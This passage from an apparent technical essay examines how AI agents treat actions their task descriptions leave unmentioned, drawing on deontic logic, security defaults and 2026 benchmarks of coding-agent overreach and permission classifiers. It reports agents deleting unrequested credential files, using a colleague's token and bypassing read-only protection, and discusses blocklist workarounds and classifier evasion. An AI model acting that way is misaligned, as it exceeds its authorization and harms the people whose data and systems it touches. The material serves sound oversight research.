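- Stable semantics, the basis of the answer-set programs described earlier, gives two models. One contains the duty to help and the other contains the ban. A cautious reasoner accepts only what is true in both, and the permission not to help is true in only one.
- Well-founded semantics gives a single model in which a claim can be true, false or undefined. Here the obligations and the weak permissions are all undefined.
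- Grounded semantics evaluates arguments instead of rules. It accepts an argument only if accepted arguments defeat everything that attacks it. The arguments for the two obligations attack each other, and each also attacks a weak permission, so it accepts none of them.

Circumscription behaves the same way when nobody has ranked the conflicting defaults. If one default requires the agent to delete old backups after a migration and another forbids deleting any backup, the minimal models disagree, so the agent can't conclude that nothing forbids the deletion.

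Governatori and Rotolo (2025), in *Deontic Argumentation*, treat this kind of result as a defect and propose a semantics that does produce the permission. They argue that two conflicting obligations from the same legal system should cancel out. If both held, a person would face a penalty whatever they did, including for complying with the law. If a court enforced only one, it would be applying a resolution that the parties could not have known when they acted. Neither obligation therefore holds, so doing the act and omitting it are both weakly permitted.

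Their method builds two sets of arguments step by step, one accepted and one rejected. It rejects an argument for an obligation if it has accepted all the premises of an argument against it. The arguments for the duty to help and for the ban therefore cause each other's rejection. The method accepts a weak permission once it has rejected every argument for the opposite obligation. Governatori and Rotolo proved that this always gives a single result with no conflicting arguments, and that it accepts everything grounded semantics accepts. Under their method, *Sea Watch 3* would have to alert the authorities and keep clear.

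The same method would give the staging agent weak permission to delete the backup simply because its two instructions conflict, which would be a poor basis for an irreversible step. Governatori and Rotolo's argument is about fairness to people who face penalties, whereas an operator mostly wants to avoid losing data. The conflict is also evidence that someone considered the deletion and objected to it, so default permission is harder to justify here than if there were no instruction about it.

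They note that legal provisions usually use the word "permission" and leave readers to work out the kind from context, but that some wording is more specific. "Authorised" indicates strong permission, while "provided that it is not forbidden" indicates weak permission. An operator who writes "delete only files you are authorised to delete" is therefore requiring that permission has been granted, not just that deletion hasn't been banned.

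### Open and closed policies

Computer security offers the most direct argument for refusal. A closed policy needs only a list of permissions, and an open one needs only a list of prohibitions. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati write in *Access Control* that later systems let administrators use both kinds of entry, which leaves some requests with no entry. Deciding on every possible request would be too much work, so these systems use an open or closed policy as the default.

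Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati report that most systems use closed policies because they give better protection. Open policies are mainly for cases that need little protection. A closed policy doesn't require long lists of permissions. An administrator can make a document public with one permission for a group that contains everyone. To give access to a thousand people except Bob, the administrator can permit the whole group and deny Bob. The operator of the staging agent could similarly permit all read-only commands in one line and forbid one of them in another.

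The default can depend on the order of two words in a configuration setting. In one version of the Apache web server, an administrator chooses the order in which the server evaluates "allow" and "deny" entries. If the order is "deny,allow", the server allows any request that matches no entry, and if it is "allow,deny", the server denies the request.

The classic argument for a closed default comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 list of principles for protecting information in computers. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credited to E. Glaser, a system should refuse access unless it has a reason to grant it. They expected designers to make mistakes, and argued that a mistake in a system of explicit permissions tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which someone quickly notices. In a system of explicit prohibitions, a mistake tends to allow access that should have been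 blocked, and this may go unnoticed in normal use.

The argument rests on the different consequences of forgetting to permit an action and forgetting to forbid one. It suits task descriptions because their writers often forget things, and it doesn't assume that most requests are harmful or that users have bad intentions. If the operator forgets to permit `request_quota` under default-deny, the migration stops, the agent reports that it has no space, and the operator adds the missing line. If the operator forgets to forbid `delete_backup` under default-permit, the agent deletes the backup, the migration succeeds, and nobody notices the mistake until someone needs to restore the old data, perhaps months later.

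However, people notice a refusal only if it gets in their way or someone tells them about it. A person denied access to a file server usually complains, but an agent that isn't allowed to run the tests could finish the migration without them and report success. The operator might then assume that the agent had tested the new table. Because the wrongful refusal goes unnoticed in this case, Saltzer and Schroeder's argument doesn't support refusing by default here. A designer can restore the argument by making the agent report every step it skipped for lack of permission. The report has to be short enough for someone to read, which is difficult if a broad default blocks dozens of routine commands.

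### When refusal leaves something running

The argument also assumes that nothing bad happens while access is denied. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, traces this assumption to the systems Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, which were meant to let people use information. Suppose Alice can read some records and asks to read more. If the system refuses, she can still read what she could before, so the refusal has made nothing worse. Massacci notes that all but one of the examples in the general part of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper are of this kind.

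Software now controls physical objects, and people often request access to stop or change what an object is already doing. If the system denies the request, the object carries on. The person has then lost control of the object, even though the software may be in an acceptable state by its own rules. Massacci therefore argues that "deny access" is a safe default only if "deny control" is a safe state.

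One of Massacci's examples is from Lappeenranta in Finland, where an attack flooded a heating system's internet connection. The heaters lost contact with their remote server and rebooted to restore it, but the connection was still blocked, so they kept rebooting until the heating shut down. After a freezing week, the solution was to disconnect the system by hand and reconnect it behind a firewall. Massacci asks what would have happened if the software had rejected manual access and required a command from the remote server. That would have been a correct application of default-deny, but it would have left the buildings cold.

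He also discusses the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots of a Boeing 737 MAX struggled against software meant to prevent stalls. He describes their attempt to pull the plane up as a request for control that the software denied. The comparison is loose, because the software was reacting to faulty sensor readings, not to a question about the pilots' permissions. But the crash does show how dangerous the existing course can be when nobody can override it.

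Massacci imagines a pilot on the ground who could take over an aircraft in trouble by satellite, and points out that the same link must not let a terrorist crash the aircraft. Granting control by default isn't safe for that link, and Massacci doesn't propose it, but refusing by default isn't safe either. He found that a US government catalogue of security measures required organizations to choose whether a system should fail open or closed, but gave no guidance on how to choose.

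Task descriptions for digital work can raise the same problem. Suppose that during the migration the agent notices a faulty job overwriting customer records, and it could end the job with `stop_job`, a command the task description doesn't mention. If it refuses to use the command, the job continues to destroy data. The side-effect methods discussed earlier have a similar weakness when they use inaction as the baseline, because they treat whatever would happen without the agent as acceptable.

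A refusal can also become unsafe partway through a plan. Declining to rename a table before the migration starts leaves the staging system as it was, but once the agent has removed the old table, declining to rename the new one leaves applications without a table to read. Checking permissions for the whole plan before the first step avoids this problem, but it doesn't help with events nobody predicted, such as the faulty job.

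### Refusal for some actions

The arguments give different results for different actions. The table below applies them to four actions that the description doesn't mention. Its entries are judgments about a typical staging system.

| Action | What silence suggests | Would someone notice a wrong refusal? | Is it safe not to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_backup` | the operator doesn't want it | yes, if the migration stops | yes |
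| `request_quota` | little | yes, if the migration stops | yes |
| `run_tests` | the operator doesn't object | perhaps not | only if someone tests the table later |
| `stop_job`, during the fault | nothing | perhaps too late | no |

The case for refusal is strongest for `delete_backup`. An operator who wanted the deletion would probably have asked for it, the deletion wouldn't count as incidental under the law of agency, and a wrong refusal does little harm and is noticed quickly. Refusing to request quota is also safe, but if such requests are routine, the agent may already have the authority to make them, though not to make an expensive one that commits the operator to a yearly contract.

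None of the arguments supports refusing to run the tests, as long as they don't affect anything outside staging. For `stop_job`, the security argument fails because inaction isn't safe. That alone doesn't justify stopping the job, since the agent may have misunderstood what the job does, and stopping it halfway could leave the records worse off.

Minimizing permission for every unmentioned action therefore goes further than these arguments justify. They support refusing actions that are hard to undo or that exercise unusual power over someone else's property, as long as doing nothing is safe and somebody will hear about the refusal. Circumscription can express this limited default with separate axioms for different kinds of action, but a designer first has to record which actions can be undone and what happens if the agent does nothing.

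None of these arguments is specific to circumscription. McCarthy oriented his list of uses toward it but supposed that the same considerations applied to other formalisms. The security argument predates his first paper on circumscription by fifteen years, since Saltzer and Schroeder dated Glaser's suggestion to 1965. A system can follow that suggestion with only a list of permitted actions and a rule to deny the rest. An answer-set program could also apply different defaults to different kinds of action. A designer might still choose circumscription because it handles exceptions and incomplete information well, but those advantages apply equally if the designer wants the agent to treat whatever the description leaves out as permitted.

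## How current agents treat silence, and when to refuse, ask or act

Agents already in use have to do something when a task description leaves something out, whether or not anyone chose a default for them. Several 2026 studies measured what they do, mostly with coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's machine.

### Overreach on ordinary coding tasks

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an action overeager if the request doesn't authorize it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads sensitive data. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, which the request doesn't mention, is the only copy of the production credentials. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five files, whereas a careful agent would delete the trash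 and ask about the rest.

The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. It covers four products (Claude Code, OpenHands, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI) and six language models, in 15 combinations. The researchers switched off confirmation prompts, so no user could stop an agent. They accepted a scenario only if an agent could finish the task without overreaching and a cautious script set off fewer traps than an overeager one. Fixed rules then checked whether each run had set off any traps. The average rate of overreach was 10.8 percent.

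A pilot in the study used 76 scenarios, each with two prompts that were identical except that one contained a block stating the scope of the user's consent. Claude Code, running GLM-4.6 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, overreached in none of the scenarios with the block and in 13, or 17.1 percent, without it. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9 percent with the block to 15.8 percent without it.

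The effect nearly disappeared in the full benchmark, which also varied the wording, the files and the traps. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4 percent of scenarios with no stated scope and 11.8 percent of those that said what was out of scope. A difference that small could easily be chance. The researchers had chosen the pilot scenarios by hand, and they describe the pilot result as an upper bound for especially sensitive cases. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, repeats the 17.1 percent figure without these qualifications. Stating the scope may help a great deal on some tasks, but an operator shouldn't expect it to prevent most overreach.

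In a sample of 50 runs, the rules flagged 25, and human reviewers agreed with 19 of those flags. The other six were false alarms, all from one type of scenario with a faulty test.

Any such rate also depends on whether the researchers treat silence as permission. Qu and colleagues count deleting `.env.old` as a violation although the user never mentioned the file. *ScopeBench* (2026) uses tasks that an agent can complete only by breaking a stated limit, and counts the same actions as permitted when the prompt states no limit. An agent that does whatever nobody has forbidden could therefore do badly on Qu and colleagues' benchmark but commit no violations in ScopeBench's unrestricted tasks.

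Overreach doesn't have to be harmful, either. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark based on 44 real cases, gives the example of an agent that reacts to its own pull request (a proposed code change) without authorization. This exceeds the assignment but does no direct damage.

### Steered tests, real sessions and user complaints

A follow-up study, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found overreach in 19.51 percent of 10,000 runs. The researchers tested 20 combinations of product and model, with 500 runs each, and deliberately favored scenarios likely to cause overreach. They sorted 1,000 scenarios into 120 groups, by 24 kinds of overreach and five ways of expressing the user's wishes.

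The program used Thompson sampling to choose which groups to test. It kept an estimate of how often each group's scenarios caused overreach and updated it after every run. Before each round, it drew a random value from the range that each estimate still allowed and picked the groups with the highest values. Groups with high or uncertain rates therefore got more runs. For variety, the program ran each kind of overreach at least 15 times per combination, which used 360 of the 500 runs and left 140 to be allocated by Thompson sampling.

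The researchers also added one or two small nudges toward overreach to each scenario. Their scoring counted any net addition or deletion of files that the user hadn't asked for, including changes a user would have accepted. They therefore call 19.51 percent an elicitation rate, not an estimate of how often agents overreach in ordinary use. The rate also covers more than silence, because only one of the five ways of expressing the user's wishes was to say nothing. The other four allowed or denied the action, explicitly or implicitly.

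The two studies rank the products' safety differently. In the first study, OpenHands had a rate of 1.1 percent with Sonnet 4.6, compared with 27.7 percent for Claude Code. The researchers attributed OpenHands's low rate to its practice of asking before continuing. In the follow-up, OpenHands had the highest average rate of the four products, and its rate with the same model was 42.8 percent. The scenarios, scoring and setup all changed between the studies, so neither ranking is a reliable guide to choosing a product.

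Newer models did better in more natural conditions. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a language model play the user for up to three more exchanges. Their 900 audits covered Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three situations. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is least concerning, the models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53. When the agent's own password or token had failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, the models used the colleague's in 1 to 6 of every 100 sessions.

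In another of their situations, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. All three models sometimes bypassed the protection. After the researchers explicitly prohibited this in the project's instruction file, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in some sessions. The first two models had apparently been treating the lack of a prohibition as permission.

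Users complain more about agents that do too much than about agents that ask too much. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) studied failures that users described and found that 7.5 percent involved actions outside the task's scope, 4.2 percent involved failing to ask before a consequential step, and 1.2 percent involved asking unnecessarily. People are probably more likely to write about a deleted database than about an annoying prompt, so these shares don't measure how often each failure happens.

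### Default settings in four working systems

Some systems put the default in a program that checks each action before it runs. Rei, the policy language behind the AgenticRei system described earlier, has a setting for this default. The examples by Joshi and colleagues use `ExplicitPermImplicitProh` (explicit permission, implicit prohibition), which denies any action that no rule permits.

AgenticRei returns one of three verdicts: PERMIT, PROHIBIT or DEFAULT-DENY. In the staging example, `email_customers` would get PROHIBIT because the operator banned it, and `run_tests` and `delete_backup` would get DEFAULT-DENY. The agent can't run any of these actions, but an operator reading the log can tell a deliberate ban from an omission. DEFAULT-DENY doesn't always indicate an omission, though, because AgenticRei also returns it when its own software fails or times out.

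*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that no fixed list can suit a general-purpose agent, because sending money is right when a user asks for a refund and wrong when the user asks for a summary of an inbox. So before the agent starts each task, a language model reads the request and the tools' documentation and writes a policy for that task, in the form of a pattern of allowed tool calls. The pattern can require the agent to read the list of transactions before sending money, and allow payments only to a person and for an amount on that list. Sapien blocks every call that doesn't fit the pattern and tells the agent why.

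Because Sapien starts from the user's request, a vague request such as "handle my inbox" produces a policy that permits a great deal. Tiffany and colleagues leave confirming irreversible actions to a separate program.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines a permission as a resource plus an action, such as reading the calendar for July. When an agent calls a tool, AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those the call needs. If any remain, it blocks the call and shows the user which permissions are missing. On web pages, however, any part that matches no rule stays visible to the agent, because most headings, logos and menus need no protection.

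AC4A lets the user choose what happens after a refusal. In Ask mode, the agent requests the missing permission. In Skip mode, it suggests a way around the blocked resource or asks how to proceed. In Infer mode, a language model drafts the permission and the user approves it. In YOLO mode, the system drafts the permission, grants it and lets the agent try again. Sharma and Grossman say this last mode offers no security beyond a log. It has the same flaw as the ranking that led the staging agent to conclude that it may delete the backup because the goal requires it.

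Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to judge whether an action fits the user's request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Tools that only read or search run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run without one, because the user can review them through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier, a language model that sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action.

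The classifier's instructions start from the rule that "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise". In practice, auto mode is more permissive. It has more than twenty block rules, which cover actions such as destroying data, weakening security or changing shared systems, and most routine commands pass. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026.

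| System | What happens to an unmentioned action | Nearest circumscription policy |
|---|---|---|
| AgenticRei | blocked | minimize Permitted |
| Sapien | blocked unless the generated policy allows it | minimize Permitted, but keep the goal reachable |
| AC4A, tool calls | blocked, and the user sees what is missing | minimize Permitted |
| AC4A, web pages | allowed if no rule matches | minimize Forbidden |
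| Auto mode | allowed for reading and project edits, otherwise judged | rank the ban on destruction above permission inside the project |

None of the four systems applies a circumscription policy by comparing models. AgenticRei comes closest because it works out in advance everything its rules imply. For plain if-then rules, the result is the smallest set of facts that satisfies them, which is the minimal model when every predicate is minimized. The same is true of basic rules in Datalog, which another system, FORGE, uses for its policies, according to Rashidi. But AgenticRei's refusals come from its default setting, not from this minimization.

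### What refusals, questions and judgments cost

Tiffany and colleagues measured how refusals affected task completion on AgentDojo, a set of 97 short tasks involving email, travel, banking and workplace chat. With Sapien, agents completed one to five fewer tasks than without it, depending on the model. The average loss was small, but 11 of the 20 task runs in which Sapien blocked something failed. Sapien had usually blocked the change the user wanted, so the agent had no other way to complete the task. In one case, the policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the database had "London Luxury".

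Agents recovered more easily on longer tasks, where they got past 84 percent of blocked actions within one retry. An unexpected obstacle can still stop them, because Sapien writes its policy before anyone knows about the obstacle. In the staging example, Sapien would probably leave out `request_quota` unless the operator had mentioned that the disk was nearly full.

Asking the user avoids some of these failures, but people stop reading the questions. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 percent by August 2026. Most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness.

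An experiment in the same report is stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. But neither point easily explains the decline within sessions, which is what one would expect from approval fatigue.

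Letting people set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Actions that no rule covered ran automatically.

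Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They usually approved when the prompts appeared. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group. The group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action individually. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the rules themselves may not have caused the gap.

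A classifier avoids the fatigue of human reviewers, but it also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's first tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its authorization. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully review every action.

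In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the branch's history, even though the user had specified only the goal.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user what to do. A wrong refusal therefore usually means one retry, which is a much smaller problem than the failures under Sapien.

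Listing forbidden commands and permitting everything else is also unreliable. Rashidi describes a study, ShellSieve, in which a language model looked for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the type of workaround. An operator who bans `delete_backup` but overlooks `purge_snapshot` has the same problem.

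### A procedure for one unmentioned action

These results suggest keeping questions rare and saving them for cases where the answer matters. An agent, or a program that checks its actions, could put each action through five questions:

1. Does the description name the action? If so, follow the description. Naming a goal doesn't count as naming every way to reach it.
2. Can the agent reverse the action? If it can't, or doesn't know, go to question 4.
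3. Does the action stay inside the area the description covers? If so, do it and report it.
4. Would the goal fail without it, leaving aside any route that is harder to reverse? If not, refuse.
5. Can someone with authority answer in time? If so, ask. If not, refuse and report what is missing.

Questions 2 and 3 use the same reasoning as auto mode's exemption for edits inside the project. Question 4 keeps the agent from asking about steps it doesn't need. The table applies the procedure to the three unmentioned actions, assuming that the tests change nothing outside staging. It also compares the results with the ranking of permission defaults that most engineers would want, with the ban on destruction first, permission inside staging second and general refusal last.

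| Action | Reversible? | Inside staging? | Does the goal require it? | Procedure | Ranked defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `run_tests` | yes | yes | not needed for the answer | act and report | permitted |
| `delete_backup`, quota available | no | yes | no | refuse | not permitted |
| `delete_backup`, no other way to free space | no | yes | yes | ask, or refuse if nobody answers | not permitted |
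| `request_quota`, disk full | yes | no | yes | ask, or refuse if nobody answers | not permitted |
| `request_quota`, enough space | yes | no | no | refuse | not permitted |

The ranked permission defaults and the procedure give different results only where the procedure has the agent ask. The defaults don't take the goal into account, so they forbid the quota request whether or not the migration depends on it. Ranking the goal above the general refusal would let the agent request quota without asking, however expensive the request.

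Circumscription can reproduce the procedure's answers for these actions if the designer ranks the rule against acting without permission above everything else and leaves the goal unranked against the three permission defaults. If the disk is full and quota is available, there are two kinds of minimal model. In one, the agent may request quota and completes the migration. In the other, it may not request quota, so it stops. The first makes an extra exception to the general refusal and the second fails the goal, so neither is preferred. Models in which the agent deletes the backup are not minimal, because requesting quota reaches the same goal without an exception to the ban on destruction.

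If only deletion can free the space, the agent must either delete the backup or stop. In every minimal model, it may run the tests. The result is therefore "undecided" exactly where the procedure requires the agent to ask, provided that the program using the result treats "undecided" as a reason to ask and not as permission.

The two methods still differ on some other actions. For example, the procedure lets the agent clear a cache it can rebuild, which the ranked defaults forbid. The procedure also assumes that waiting is safe, so under question 5 the agent leaves the faulty job from the earlier example running if nobody answers. An operator who wants the agent to use `stop_job` in an emergency has to say so beforehand.

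The timing of a question may matter as much as its content. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect changes of mind about the work rather than safety concerns, but they suggest that people read the plans. The staging agent could check the disk before it starts and include the quota request in its plan. The operator would then answer one question about the migration, when stopping would waste no work.
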